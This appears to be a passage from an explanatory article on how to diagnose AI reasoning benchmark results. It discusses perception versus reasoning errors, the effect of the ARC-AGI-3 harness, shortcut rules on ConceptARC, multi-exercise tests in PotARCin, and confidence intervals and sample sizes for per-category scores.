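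The share of failures attributed to reasoning depends on how failures with more than one cause are counted. Suppose a model misreads 60% of puzzles and, independently, can't work out the rule in 50%. It solves 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% and fails 80%. Misreading contributes to 75% of the failures (60 out of 80), and faulty reasoning to 62.5% (50 out of 80). Many failures have both causes, so a report that assigns only one cause to each failure will understate whichever cause comes later.

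### Does the description stage also reason?

Wang and colleagues attribute the whole improvement from descriptions to better perception, but some of it may come from reasoning done while describing. Although describing the images one at a time keeps the model from finding the rule early, many operations take place within a single image. A model that writes "three red squares inside a yellow frame" has already counted and tested containment. For task 0520fde7, a model that wrote "two three-by-three panels on either side of a grey line" would already have split the grid. The prompt also tells the model what kinds of features to mention, and picking out the relevant features is part of solving an ARC puzzle.

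The two-stage model also writes more text before it answers, which may raise its score for reasons unrelated to image perception. A fairer comparison would let the one-stage model write notes of the same length about all the images together.

Another of the team's experiments avoids this problem. When GPT-4o wrote the ACRE descriptions and LLaVA-1.5 did the reasoning, accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 34.5% when LLaVA-1.5 wrote the descriptions itself. GPT-4o scored 93.0% on its own. Adding a description stage can't explain the difference, because both LLaVA-1.5 tests had one. GPT-4o also couldn't have solved the tasks while writing the descriptions, because it described the demonstrations one by one and ACRE requires comparing several. Misperception therefore best explains most of LLaVA-1.5's failures on ACRE. The evidence is much weaker for ARC, where more of the reasoning takes place within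 each grid. Both models are also well behind current ones.

### Clicks that land nowhere

*GUI-PRIMITIVES* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) separates seeing from reasoning more directly. It gives models a computer screenshot and an instruction to click on an element in a given relation to another, such as the button to the left of Save. Each of the 994 items has a twin with the same screenshot but a different relation, such as "right" instead of "left", so a different candidate element is correct. The benchmark covers seven kinds of relation, and models answer with the coordinates of a point.

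Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 19 models, clicked inside the right element on 31.3% of items. Every model scored below 50% on containment, occlusion, alignment and proximity. The models could click anywhere on the screen, and their clicks missed both candidate elements on 60% to 92% of items. Scores below the 50% expected from a random choice between the two candidates therefore don't by themselves show that the models systematically confuse "inside" with "outside".

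When a click landed on one of the two candidates, it hit the right one 89% to 90% of the time for horizontal position, vertical position and proximity, and 82% of the time for position in a list. A low score on these relations therefore mostly reflects a failure to locate either candidate. For containment and occlusion, the click hit the right one only about 55% of the time, which isn't significantly different from chance, so low scores there may reflect real failures to use the relation. But Jahin and Parvez could test containment and occlusion only on computer-generated screenshots.

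These percentages come from the minority of items on which a model found a candidate, and those items may be easier. The averages also don't show a bias towards the left. Clicks on a candidate were correct 97.2% of the time for "left of" but only 71.7% for "right of".

Some of the misses were small. On the generated screenshots, 60% to 76% of clicks landed inside or near the target, even where far fewer landed inside it. Prompting Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason about the relation before clicking raised its accuracy by only half a point. The model named the relation correctly but then gave the wrong coordinates.

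Jahin and Parvez also marked the two candidates on the screenshot and asked models to choose between the marks:

| Model | Unmarked | Marked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22% | 57% |
| OS-Atlas-Base-7B | 10% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31% | 40% |

A model that picks a mark at random will be right half the time, so a large gain can come from guessing alone. OS-Atlas gained 42 points but scored only about as well as guessing would. Only GPT-5's 87% is good evidence that a model could interpret most of the relations and had been failing to find the elements. Claude's 40% is below chance, so the marked version must have caused it some other difficulty, perhaps with the answer format.

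### How large is the share of perception errors?

Perception is still a weak point for much newer models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. More reasoning time helped much less on visual tasks than on text and symbols, as one would expect if the models had misread the input and then reasoned carefully about it.

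Kelly and colleagues designed each original prompt to test a single ability, so that a failure would point to its cause, but this is hard to do with pictures. One object-counting prompt asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. A model has to find the mugs, identify which are in the foreground, detect the steam, exclude the steaming mugs and count the rest. A wrong total could come from any of these steps. The 73% also depends on which prompts are in the exam, and the team kept only original prompts that at least one of five trial models had failed.

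*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) assigns a cause to each failure instead of relying on the type of question. Of 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models on visual tasks, it attributes 53% to perception, 41% to "latent inference" and 5% to abstract reasoning. These shares depend heavily on the definitions. Perception here includes judging which way something faces and how objects line up, which other benchmarks would classify as spatial reasoning. Counting latent inference as reasoning would raise reasoning's share to 46%.

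*HumanSightBench* (2026) divides perception into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra came first or tied for first in 14 of them but scored lower than Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception. An analyst who gives both models the same coloured puzzles as images may therefore be comparing their colour perception as well as their reasoning.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its error types

The test software for ARC-AGI-3 gives models each screen as text, so misreading images can't explain their early scores. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes this benchmark, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, as a set of turn-based environments. They work like small puzzle games in which a player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, rules and goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need, so solving a level in more actions earns less credit.

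In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports what the foundation found in 160 replays of their games. Its staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They identified three common errors:

- **A true local effect but a false world model.** By step 6 of one game, Opus had noticed that one button rotates a container and another pours paint. It never combined the two to paint the target pattern.
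- **A false analogy with a known game.** GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout.
- **Solving a level without learning the game.** Opus finished a level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character. The next level required pushing and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered.

The two models also seemed to fail differently. Opus settled on wrong theories too confidently, while GPT-5.5 kept switching between theories about what kind of game it was playing. Part of this comparison uses different test conditions. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize used a separate run that prompted it for explanations.

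### Two settings in the harness

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offered another explanation for low scores. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest messages.

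OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI clearly benefits when its models score higher, but it describes the changes precisely enough for others to check them.

ARC Prize then began to report results from two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores from September, in per cent:

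| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The headline comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, uses the best score in each column. At the same effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 80 points. The harness also affects conclusions about reasoning. With the Standard harness, raising the effort from low to max more than triples the score, so the games seem to require a lot of reasoning at each move. With the Provider Adapter, effort hardly changes the score.

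By December, the strongest models had almost no failures left to diagnose. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. Faisal notes that GPT-6.2 got its score with a provider adapter.

The list doesn't name the harness behind each score, which makes some comparisons misleading. It shows GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, an apparent gain of 92 points. The July figure matches GPT-5.6 Sol's score with the official harness, while the September figure matches GPT-6 Astra's with the Provider Adapter. On the Standard harness, the gain was about 55 points.

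### Which of the May diagnoses survive?

Two of the three error types are to be expected from a system that loses its reasoning after every action. Opus failed to connect something it noticed at step 4 with something it noticed at step 6, but the replays don't show whether it would have succeeded with its earlier reasoning in view. A model that no longer has its reasons for a move may also struggle to carry a lesson into the next level. GPT-5.5's habit of reopening settled questions could have the same cause.

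A model can mistake a game for Breakout from a single screen, so that error is harder to attribute to the harness. The error might still last longer if the model loses the evidence against it.

The harness doesn't fully explain the low scores. OpenAI ran its experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol, not on the two models in the replays. Even with both settings changed, that model scored below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester. GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, so a stronger model could overcome much of the handicap. ARC Prize found that Astra kept unusually precise and compact notes, recording objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in its own shorthand.

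A low score on the Standard harness may reflect poor note-taking instead of an inability to infer rules. ARC Prize defends the harness by arguing that a future general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down, which is reasonable to test. Rerunning the May games with the same two models and their reasoning preserved would show how many of the errors remain.

Frieder built note-taking into a system for the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition. Each agent tries short sequences of actions and records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts in files that outlast its working context. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an open model. It also had specially trained weights and other improvements, so we can't tell from its score how much the notes contributed.

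### Controls that separate the causes

An evaluator can test these explanations by changing one part of a task while keeping its rule the same. Each change can also make the operation itself easier, so the evaluator must design it carefully.

An evaluator can test whether a model misreads images by giving it the same puzzle as a picture and as text. If the model solves only the text version, it can apply the rule and probably misreads the picture. Failure on both is less informative, because a model can also fail to recognise a shape in text. Text gives every colour exactly, but two cells that touch vertically may be dozens of characters apart.

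Supplying a list of objects removes more of the perceptual work. For the test grid of 0520fde7, the list could give the blue cells by row and column within each panel:

```
Left panel:   (1,1) (1,3) (2,2) (3,1) (3,3)
Right panel:  (1,1) (1,3) (2,1) (2,3) (3,2)
```

A solver now only has to find the pairs that appear in both lists and colour those cells red. But the panels are already split and aligned in the lists. If the columns were numbered across the whole grid, the right panel's top corners would be (1,5) and (1,7), and the solver would still have to align the panels. In a counting task, a numbered list would reveal the answer. The evaluator should therefore decide which operations to test before writing the list, and check that the solver still has to perform them.

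Asking for a program instead of a grid tests whether a model's errors come from writing the output. On a large grid, even rare mistakes in single cells will often make the answer wrong. With a short program, the computer fills in the cells. If accuracy rises, the model had probably inferred the rule but made mistakes in applying it or writing the answer. The program also does any counting or sorting, so this test can't show whether the model can do either by itself. For a counting task, asking for just the number is a better test because the model still has to count but doesn't have to draw a grid.

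Categories can differ in ways unrelated to their operations, so an evaluator should compare puzzles with matching surface features. Suppose a model solves 80% of puzzles on small grids and 40% on large ones, whatever the operation. If a quarter of the reflection puzzles and three quarters of the counting puzzles use large grids, the model will score 70% on reflection and 50% on counting. Comparing only puzzles of the same size would remove the entire gap. The evaluator should also match the number of objects and how the solver has to draw the answer. A generator can produce matching sets, but an existing benchmark may contain few suitable pairs.

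The obvious control for the harness is to run the same model on the same tasks at the same effort setting, both with its earlier reasoning kept and with it removed.

Testing one cause at a time can still miss part of the problem. In the invented example, the model solves 20% of the puzzles. Perfect perception would raise its score to 50%, and perfect reasoning would raise it to 40%. Those gains total only 50 of the missing 80 points. The other 30 points come from puzzles on which the model fails at both, so neither fix alone would help. An evaluator has to apply the controls together as well as separately to find these puzzles.

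## Does a high category score show that the model has learned the operation?

High scores can mislead too. If a model solves 28 of 30 grids labelled Count, we can only conclude that it can count if a model that couldn't count would have failed most of them.

In an invented puzzle, the solver has to draw a bar as long as the number of red squares in a row of cells. The demonstrations have 2, 3 and 4 red squares, in rows that are 5, 7 and 9 cells wide. A model that halves the width and rounds down gets 2, 3 and 4 without counting the red squares. If the test row is 11 cells wide, the model also gets the test right when five squares are red, but not when three are.

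A model may also have seen the puzzle, or thousands like it, during training. Or it may be able to apply the rule from input to output but not use it in any other way, such as working backwards from an output.

### Rules that fit by accident

Real ARC tasks also have rival rules. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) works through task 3a301edc, in which the solver has to draw a border of the right thickness. One rule takes the thickness from the side of a shape. Another takes the larger of the width of a gap and the difference between two colour codes. The two rules agree on all five demonstrations, but on the test grid the first gives the correct thickness, 4, and the second gives 5.

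That test grid happens to separate the rules, but other test grids don't. *ARCANA* (2026), another set of abstract puzzles, adds or changes demonstrations until only one rule fits. This eliminates the rival rules that were anticipated, but a model may find others.

*Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) points out that ARC-like benchmarks usually supply the correct grids but not the rules behind them, which makes it hard to tell whether a model learned the intended logic. One remedy is to ask the model to state its rule.

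### Asking for the rule as well as the grid

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked three models from 2025 (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) to do this on ConceptARC's 480 test grids. The models saw each puzzle once as text, with digits for colours, and once as an image, and they could run Python code. For comparison, the team used unpublished rules from the people in the 2023 ConceptARC study, who had seen the puzzles as images.

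The team sorted the rules by hand into three classes. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects:

- **Correct and intended:** Claude's rule was to remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions.
- **Correct but unintended:** Gemini sorted the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removed the first two. This fits every demonstration but gave the wrong test grid.
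- **Incorrect:** o3 removed all the smallest objects, which doesn't fit every demonstration.

Four team members independently labelled the same 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed on 84.8% of the labels on average. The table gives the results in per cent. The second column covers all 480 grids, right or wrong, and "another rule" means an unintended or incorrect one.

| | Accuracy | Stated the intended rule | Right grids with another rule | Wrong grids with the intended rule |
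|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6 | 57.3 | 27.2 | 9.4 |
| Gemini, text | 60.4 | 46.0 | 27.6 | 5.8 |
| Claude, text | 55.0 | 57.5 | 18.6 | 29.6 |
| o3, images | 29.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 27.6 |
| Gemini, images | 5.8 | 23.5 | 21.5 | 20.1 |
| Claude, images | 6.9 | 14.4 | 39.4 | 11.2 |
| People, images | 73.0 | – | 7.3 | – |

With text input, o3 solved slightly more grids than people did on their first attempt, but it stated the intended rule for only 57% of them. Accuracy overstates how often o3 and Gemini found the intended idea, by 18 and 14 points respectively. It doesn't do so for Claude, which often stated the right rule and then gave a wrong grid. Some of those grids were wrong only in their format, and accepting other formats would raise Claude's accuracy from 55.0% to 59.2%.

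On text puzzles, o3's grid was right 96% of the time (264 of 275) when it stated the intended rule, but only 55% of the time (76 of 137) when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations. Hard puzzles may cause both more unintended rules and more wrong grids, so the type of rule may not explain the whole difference.

Some shortcuts use the digits. In a puzzle about which colour lies above another, o3 looked for the colour with the highest number, which happened to work in the demonstrations. Others check single cells instead of using an idea about objects. Gemini decided whether a cell was inside a shape by checking whether a path of empty cells led from the cell's neighbours to the edge of the grid.

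More test grids can expose a shortcut, and Engdahl and colleagues report that BDH-CQ solved some but not all of the grids in 52 of ConceptARC's 160 tasks. But some shortcuts pass every grid. In a puzzle about stacked shapes, Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding rectangle instead of the shape at the bottom of the stack. That rule gives the right answer on all three of the task's test grids.

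Shortcuts are also more common in some categories than others. On text puzzles, unintended rules made up about 30% of the models' correct rules in an average category. The share was 71% for Top and Bottom 3D, the category with the stacked shapes, and 52% for Clean Up. A high score on Top and Bottom 3D would therefore be weak evidence that these models understood depth.

The models' accuracy on Count was 77% to 87% with text, compared with 61% for people. On Clean Up it was 23% to 47%, compared with 89% for people. Beger and colleagues note that Count answers are often small grids that are easy to produce, while Clean Up requires copying most of the input. The models could also use Python to count. A high Count score here may therefore reflect easy answers and access to Python as well as an ability to count.

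### Why text and images mislead in different ways

In a text puzzle, the model receives the exact value of every cell, so it can apply a complicated rule accurately whether or not that rule is the intended one. Digits also have an order that colours in a picture lack, which creates extra shortcuts. Accuracy can therefore be higher than the share of puzzles for which the model found the intended rule.

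With images, the models often misjudged the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place. The team found visual errors in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. Accuracy understated how often the models found the rule, by 11 points for o3, 18 for Gemini and 8 for Claude, because they sometimes stated the right rule but produced the wrong grid. All three also stated the intended rule less often with images than with text, so images made the rule harder to find as well as harder to apply.

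All this assumes that the models used the rules they stated. The team checked whether each grid matched its stated rule, and more than 90% did in every setting. However, a model could still find the answer one way and describe another way of getting the same grid.

The comparison with people is less secure. The 2023 study collected people's rules only for correct grids, and the team couldn't classify 18.8% of those. If all of them were shortcuts, people's 7.3% would rise to 26%, about the same as o3's share. That is unlikely, but the true gap may be smaller than it appears in the table. People also never saw the digits, so they couldn't have used the numerical shortcuts. Beger and colleagues accept that people might use some of these shortcuts if they saw the puzzles as text, but argue that high accuracy on text puzzles doesn't establish humanlike reasoning.

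Each label describes a single attempt and may change when the model tries the same puzzle again. The team ran each model three times on 48 text puzzles without Python. The overall share of rules in each class was stable, but a model's rule fell into the same class all three times on only 54% to 56% of the puzzles.

### Memorised and familiar puzzles

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of contamination. In the more severe kind, the training data contains the test items or near copies, and the model can recall the answers. In the other, the training data contains many similar items. A model that has seen three school maths questions may have to reason about the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may complete a familiar pattern.

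Private test sets protect mainly against the first kind. Even so, Chollet and colleagues warn that ARC-AGI-2's semi-private tasks could leak because evaluators send them to commercial models. The ARC Prize Foundation has also found signs of familiarity with the format. Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning on one task referred to the digits 3 and 6 as green and magenta, although the input didn't mention colours. This suggests that the model had learned ARC's usual colour code, but not that it had been trained on that particular puzzle.

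Beger and colleagues tested for familiarity by replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "@", which leaves every rule about shapes and colours unchanged. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the public evaluation tasks fell in both runs:

| | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5% | 13.5% |

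The team concludes that training on ARC tasks has fitted the model to the digits. Rows of punctuation might also be harder for a language model to read for other reasons. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would keep the characters familiar but break shortcuts that depend on the order of the digits.

### Five uses of one rule

A person who can define a haiku can usually recognise one too, so an examiner can test their understanding with only a few questions. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that such a test works for models only if they misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. If they don't, a model can pass the test without understanding the concept. Seven models defined 32 concepts, such as the sunk cost fallacy, correctly 94% of the time. After a correct definition, they still misjudged about 28% of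 examples, failed 40% of the time when asked to write an example, and failed 40% of the time when asked to edit one.

In September 2026, Beger and colleagues adapted this method to ARC in PotARCin. A model sees a task's demonstrations and then has to use the rule in five ways:

1. **Define:** write the rule as a Python program. The program must be right on the original pairs, about 250 stored examples and 50 new ones.
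2. **Classify:** judge whether each of five new pairs follows the rule. All five judgements must be right.
3. **Generate:** make a new pair that follows the rule.
4. **Edit:** repair a pair that breaks the rule, without changing more than 70% of the cells in either grid.
5. **Invert:** given an output, supply an input that would produce it.

The team checks the answers with a program that implements the official rule. Each exercise takes place in a separate conversation. The team ran five models twice on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. In the table, "ordinary" is the usual ARC exercise with one attempt, and all scores are percentages.

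| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 89.1 | 87.6 | 63.4 | 72.9 |
| Define | 73.6 | 79.2 | 66.8 | 64.5 | 56.6 |
| Classify | 83.8 | 75.9 | 71.5 | 63.5 | 42.4 |
| Generate | 77.2 | 88.0 | 78.9 | 71.8 | 64.6 |
| Edit | 84.0 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 79.6 | 68.6 |
| Invert | 85.1 | 88.2 | 91.0 | 85.8 | 76.6 |
| All five | 46.6 | 58.2 | 37.6 | 38.6 | 20.6 |
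| Independence baseline | 34.0 | 40.0 | 30.2 | 20.1 | 8.1 |

The share of tasks on which a model passed all five exercises was 25 to 52 points below its ordinary accuracy. The ranking of the models also changed. Gemini and Claude had almost the same ordinary accuracy, but Gemini led by 20.6 points on this stricter measure. Kimi had the lowest ordinary accuracy, yet it matched Claude on the stricter measure and scored nearly twice as high as MiniMax.

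The models showed little sign of learning rules that work in only one direction, although language models trained on "A is B" can fail to learn "B is A", a problem called the reversal curse. Of the five exercises, every model did best on inversion. Inversion can be easier than applying the rule, because any valid input counts. For 0520fde7, a solver can make both panels blue wherever the output is red and leave every other cell empty. The team noticed that models often chose the simplest valid answer.

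### How much of the drop is arithmetic?

Passing five tests is harder than passing one, even for a model equally good at all of them. The independence baseline is the share of tasks on which a model would pass all five exercises if its failures were independent. For GPT-5.4 it is 0.736 × 0.838 × 0.772 × 0.840 × 0.851, or 34.0%, so its fall from 84.2% to 46.6% is less striking than it looks. Every model beat its baseline by 7 to 18 percentage points, because a task that is hard in one exercise tends to be hard in the others.

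At the other extreme, a model's failures would overlap as much as possible, and its score on all five would equal its lowest single score, which is 73.6% for GPT-5.4. Of GPT-5.4's 38-point drop, 11 points are therefore because writing a program is harder for it than the ordinary exercise, and 27 are because it fails different exercises on different tasks. Kimi's whole drop is because it fails different exercises on different tasks.

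Those scattered failures could mean that a model can use a rule in some ways but not others, or that it is inconsistent. To separate these explanations, the team took 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five exercises and repeated each exercise ten times. At least one failure appeared in 25.5% of trials that used all five exercises once, compared with 20.2% of trials that used a single exercise five times. Most of the failures would therefore have appeared through repetition alone. The remaining difference is statistically significant, but it depends on the Generate exercise. Without that exercise, the figures are 15.0% and 14.4%.

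The two main runs also show this inconsistency. GPT-5.4 passed all five exercises on 185 tasks in one run and 188 in the other, but passed only 146 of them in both. Kimi passed 162 and 147, with 102 in common. A model's total can therefore stay about the same even when many of the tasks it passes change.

Another control compares a model's program with its other answers. When the program was right on the original pairs but another answer was wrong, the program agreed with that answer only 21.1% of the time. Beger and colleagues take this as evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. But a program that implements the true rule must disagree with a wrong answer, so low agreement is nearly guaranteed. The frequency of such wrong answers is more informative. By the team's counts, models with a correct program still misjudged 7% of the pairs they had to classify, and failed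 16% of the Generate exercises and 10% of the Invert exercises. Models do contradict their own correct programs, then, but much less often than the drop in the headline score suggests.

### Fifty new tasks

OpenAI and Anthropic have trained some models on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, so the team also wrote 50 new tasks, called P-ARC. Ordinary accuracy on these ranged from 17% for Kimi to 64% for Claude. The share of tasks on which a model got all five exercises right ranged from 1% for MiniMax to 8% for Claude. Of the five exercises, every model scored lowest on writing a program, at 6% to 25%.

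The lower scores on P-ARC don't measure how much the models had memorised, because P-ARC is also harder than ARC-AGI-1, by the team's estimate. The classification scores are especially weak evidence of understanding, because calling every pair invalid would score 16% on P-ARC, while MiniMax scored 14% and Gemini 19%.

The team sorted the tasks by their main operation:

| Main operation | Tasks |
|---|---|
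| Physics and motion, such as falling or bouncing | 9 |
| Rotation, reflection, scaling and wrapping | 8 |
| Symmetry, completion and repair | 8 |
| Connecting shapes and finding paths | 7 |
| Constraints and logic, such as sudoku or XOR | 6 |
| Assembling objects | 5 |
| Mapping colours or other attributes | 5 |
| No clear category | 2 |

The paper doesn't report accuracy for these categories. Breaking down the scores on all five exercises would mean little, because even Claude passed only 8 of its 100 attempts (50 tasks in two runs). The ordinary scores would allow a rough comparison of the categories.

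### Strictness, effort and the missing human scores

The team checks some of the five exercises more strictly than others, so their ranking can't show which use of a rule is hardest. A program has to be right on about 300 grids, while inverting an input requires only one correct grid. Classification requires five correct judgements, so a model with 95% accuracy on each would pass only 77% of the time.

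The team tried up to 10,000 further grids on GPT-5.4's programs for the 20 selected tasks, and no result changed. But those programs had already passed, so the extra grids don't show whether the strict check unfairly failed other programs. Of the programs that failed, 84% ran but returned at least one wrong grid. Beger and colleagues attribute these failures to wrong rules, though a programming mistake can also produce a wrong grid.

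The pass rate also depends on how varied the test examples are. PotARCin's generators produce examples close to the original demonstrations. On re-arc's more varied examples, the programs' pass rate fell to about 3%. In task a85d4709, for instance, the demonstrations are all three cells wide, while re-arc's grids vary in width and follow a broader rule that a solver would have little reason to infer.

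Most models ran at low reasoning effort to save money. The ordinary exercise used the same settings, so unequal effort doesn't explain the drop, but more effort might reduce it. Turning off Claude's reasoning lowered its score on all five exercises from 37.6% to 21.8%. The team didn't test a higher effort setting for every model.

Nobody has tested people on all five exercises. The P-ARC team showed each task to colleagues, usually two or three, and kept it if at least one produced the right output within several attempts. Mancoridis and colleagues' study also lacks a human score. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they don't measure how often people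 make them. Many people couldn't write the Python program in PotARCin, but they could attempt the other four exercises on the same tasks. Their results would show how much of the models' inconsistency people share.

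## How many items does a category need?

The 50 new tasks in PotARCin fall into categories of two to nine tasks each. In categories this small, a single task changes the score by at least 11 percentage points, and a different choice of tasks could have produced a different weakest category. Splitting a benchmark always makes scores more sensitive to individual tasks, because each category has fewer tasks than the whole benchmark.

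Suppose a model would solve a share p of all the items one could write for a category, and the category contains n of them, chosen independently. The standard error, or typical chance error, of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). Since n is under a square root, dividing a benchmark into 16 equal categories makes the standard error four times as large. For accuracies near 50%, the 95% margins are roughly these:

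| Items in the category | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±26 |
| 25 | ±18 |
| 50 | ±13 |
| 100 | ±10 |
| 385 | ±5 |
| 1,000 | ±3 |

### Wilson intervals for BDH-CQ

The usual 95% interval, the measured accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for small categories. For 9 right answers out of 10 it extends to 109%, and for 10 out of 10 it has no width, which would mean the true accuracy is exactly 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks with known true accuracy. Even with 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the results, were also too narrow. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval.

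The Wilson interval contains every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured accuracy, where the standard error comes from p itself instead of from the measured score. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives, for a measured accuracy a and z = 1.96:

```
centre      =  (a + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
half-width  =  (z/2n) · √(4n·a(1 − a) + z²) / (1 + z²/n)
```

For a score of 9 out of 10, the interval has a centre of 78.9% and a half-width of 19.3 points. The table applies the formula to BDH-CQ, the small model from the length and depth tests, using its strict task accuracy on ConceptARC under pass@2.

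| Tasks solved | Concepts | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | Filled and Not Filled, Top and Bottom 2D | 59.6–98.2% |
| 8 of 10 | Extend to Boundary, Clean Up | 49.0–94.3% |
| 7 of 10 | Horizontal and Vertical, Top and Bottom 3D, Extract Objects | 39.7–89.2% |
| 6 of 10 | Center, Complete Shape, Count | 31.3–83.2% |
| 5 of 10 | Above and Below, Move to Boundary | 23.7–76.3% |
| 4 of 10 | Inside and Outside, Same and Different | 16.8–68.7% |
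| 2 of 10 | Copy, Order | 5.7–51.0% |

The intervals for 2/10 and 9/10 don't overlap, because the first ends at 51.0% and the second starts at 59.6%. Engdahl and colleagues are wrong to write that they "overlap broadly". The intervals for 2/10 and 7/10 do overlap, but overlap is only a rough guide, and a direct test is better. By Fisher's exact test, if two concepts were equally hard, the probability of a gap as large as 2 against 7 would be about 7%, and the probability of a gap as large as 2 against 9 would be about 0.5%. Engdahl and colleagues are right in their general warning that these counts are a profile and not a reliable ranking.

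NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary of a report by the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. These intervals estimate generalized accuracy. BDH-CQ solved 9 of those 10 tasks, so its benchmark accuracy is 90%. The range of 59.6% to 98.2% is for the wider population of similar tasks, and it assumes that the ten are like a random draw from that population.

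It also assumes that the tasks were new to the model, which is doubtful here. Engdahl and colleagues list ConceptARC among BDH-CQ's training data. They say that training included no demonstration pairs from evaluation tasks, but this probably refers to the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, and they identify no ConceptARC tasks that they held back. When they reran the benchmark with meaningless task names, the total barely changed (96 tasks instead of 95), but they acknowledge that this doesn't make ConceptARC a fresh benchmark. No confidence interval corrects for such exposure. The length and depth tests are cleaner evidence because the team generated those tasks after training.

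### Planning the size of a category

An evaluator who wants a margin of ±5 points near 50% can set 1.96 standard errors equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

```
n  =  1.96² · 0.5 · 0.5 / 0.05²  =  384.2,  so 385 items
```

A margin of ±10 points needs only 97. Sixteen categories at ±5 points would need 6,160 items.

Comparing two scores takes more data than estimating one, because both contain error. Suppose one model's true accuracy is 55% and another's is 45%, and each answers its own set of n items. The measured gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. For that to happen 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

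```
n  =  (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.55·0.45 + 0.45·0.55) / 0.10²  ≈  390 items per model
```

With ten items per model, the same arithmetic gives a detectable gap of about 60 points. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 guide from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, recommends this kind of power analysis when choosing a benchmark. It also recommends measuring the components of an ability separately, and following both recommendations can make a benchmark expensive.

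Testing both models on the same items reduces the number needed. Suppose both models solve 37% of the items, both fail 37%, only the better model solves 18%, and only the weaker one solves 8%. The accuracies are again 55% and 45%, but only the 26% of items on which the models disagree affect the comparison. The required number falls to about 197 items in total.

Engdahl and colleagues compared two effort settings of BDH-CQ in this way on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The standard setting solved 118 tasks and the minimum setting solved 111. Both solved 105 of these, so the comparison depends on the 13 that only the standard setting solved and the 6 that only the minimum setting solved. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 17% of the time. Treating the two runs as separate samples would give a margin of about ±6.3 points on the difference. Pairing them reduces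 the margin to about ±2.1 points, which is still larger than the observed difference of 1.75 points.

Pairing helps when comparing two models on counting, but not when comparing one model's counting with its sorting, because the two operations are tested on different items. Showing that a model is 10 points worse at one operation than at another therefore still takes several hundred items in each category.

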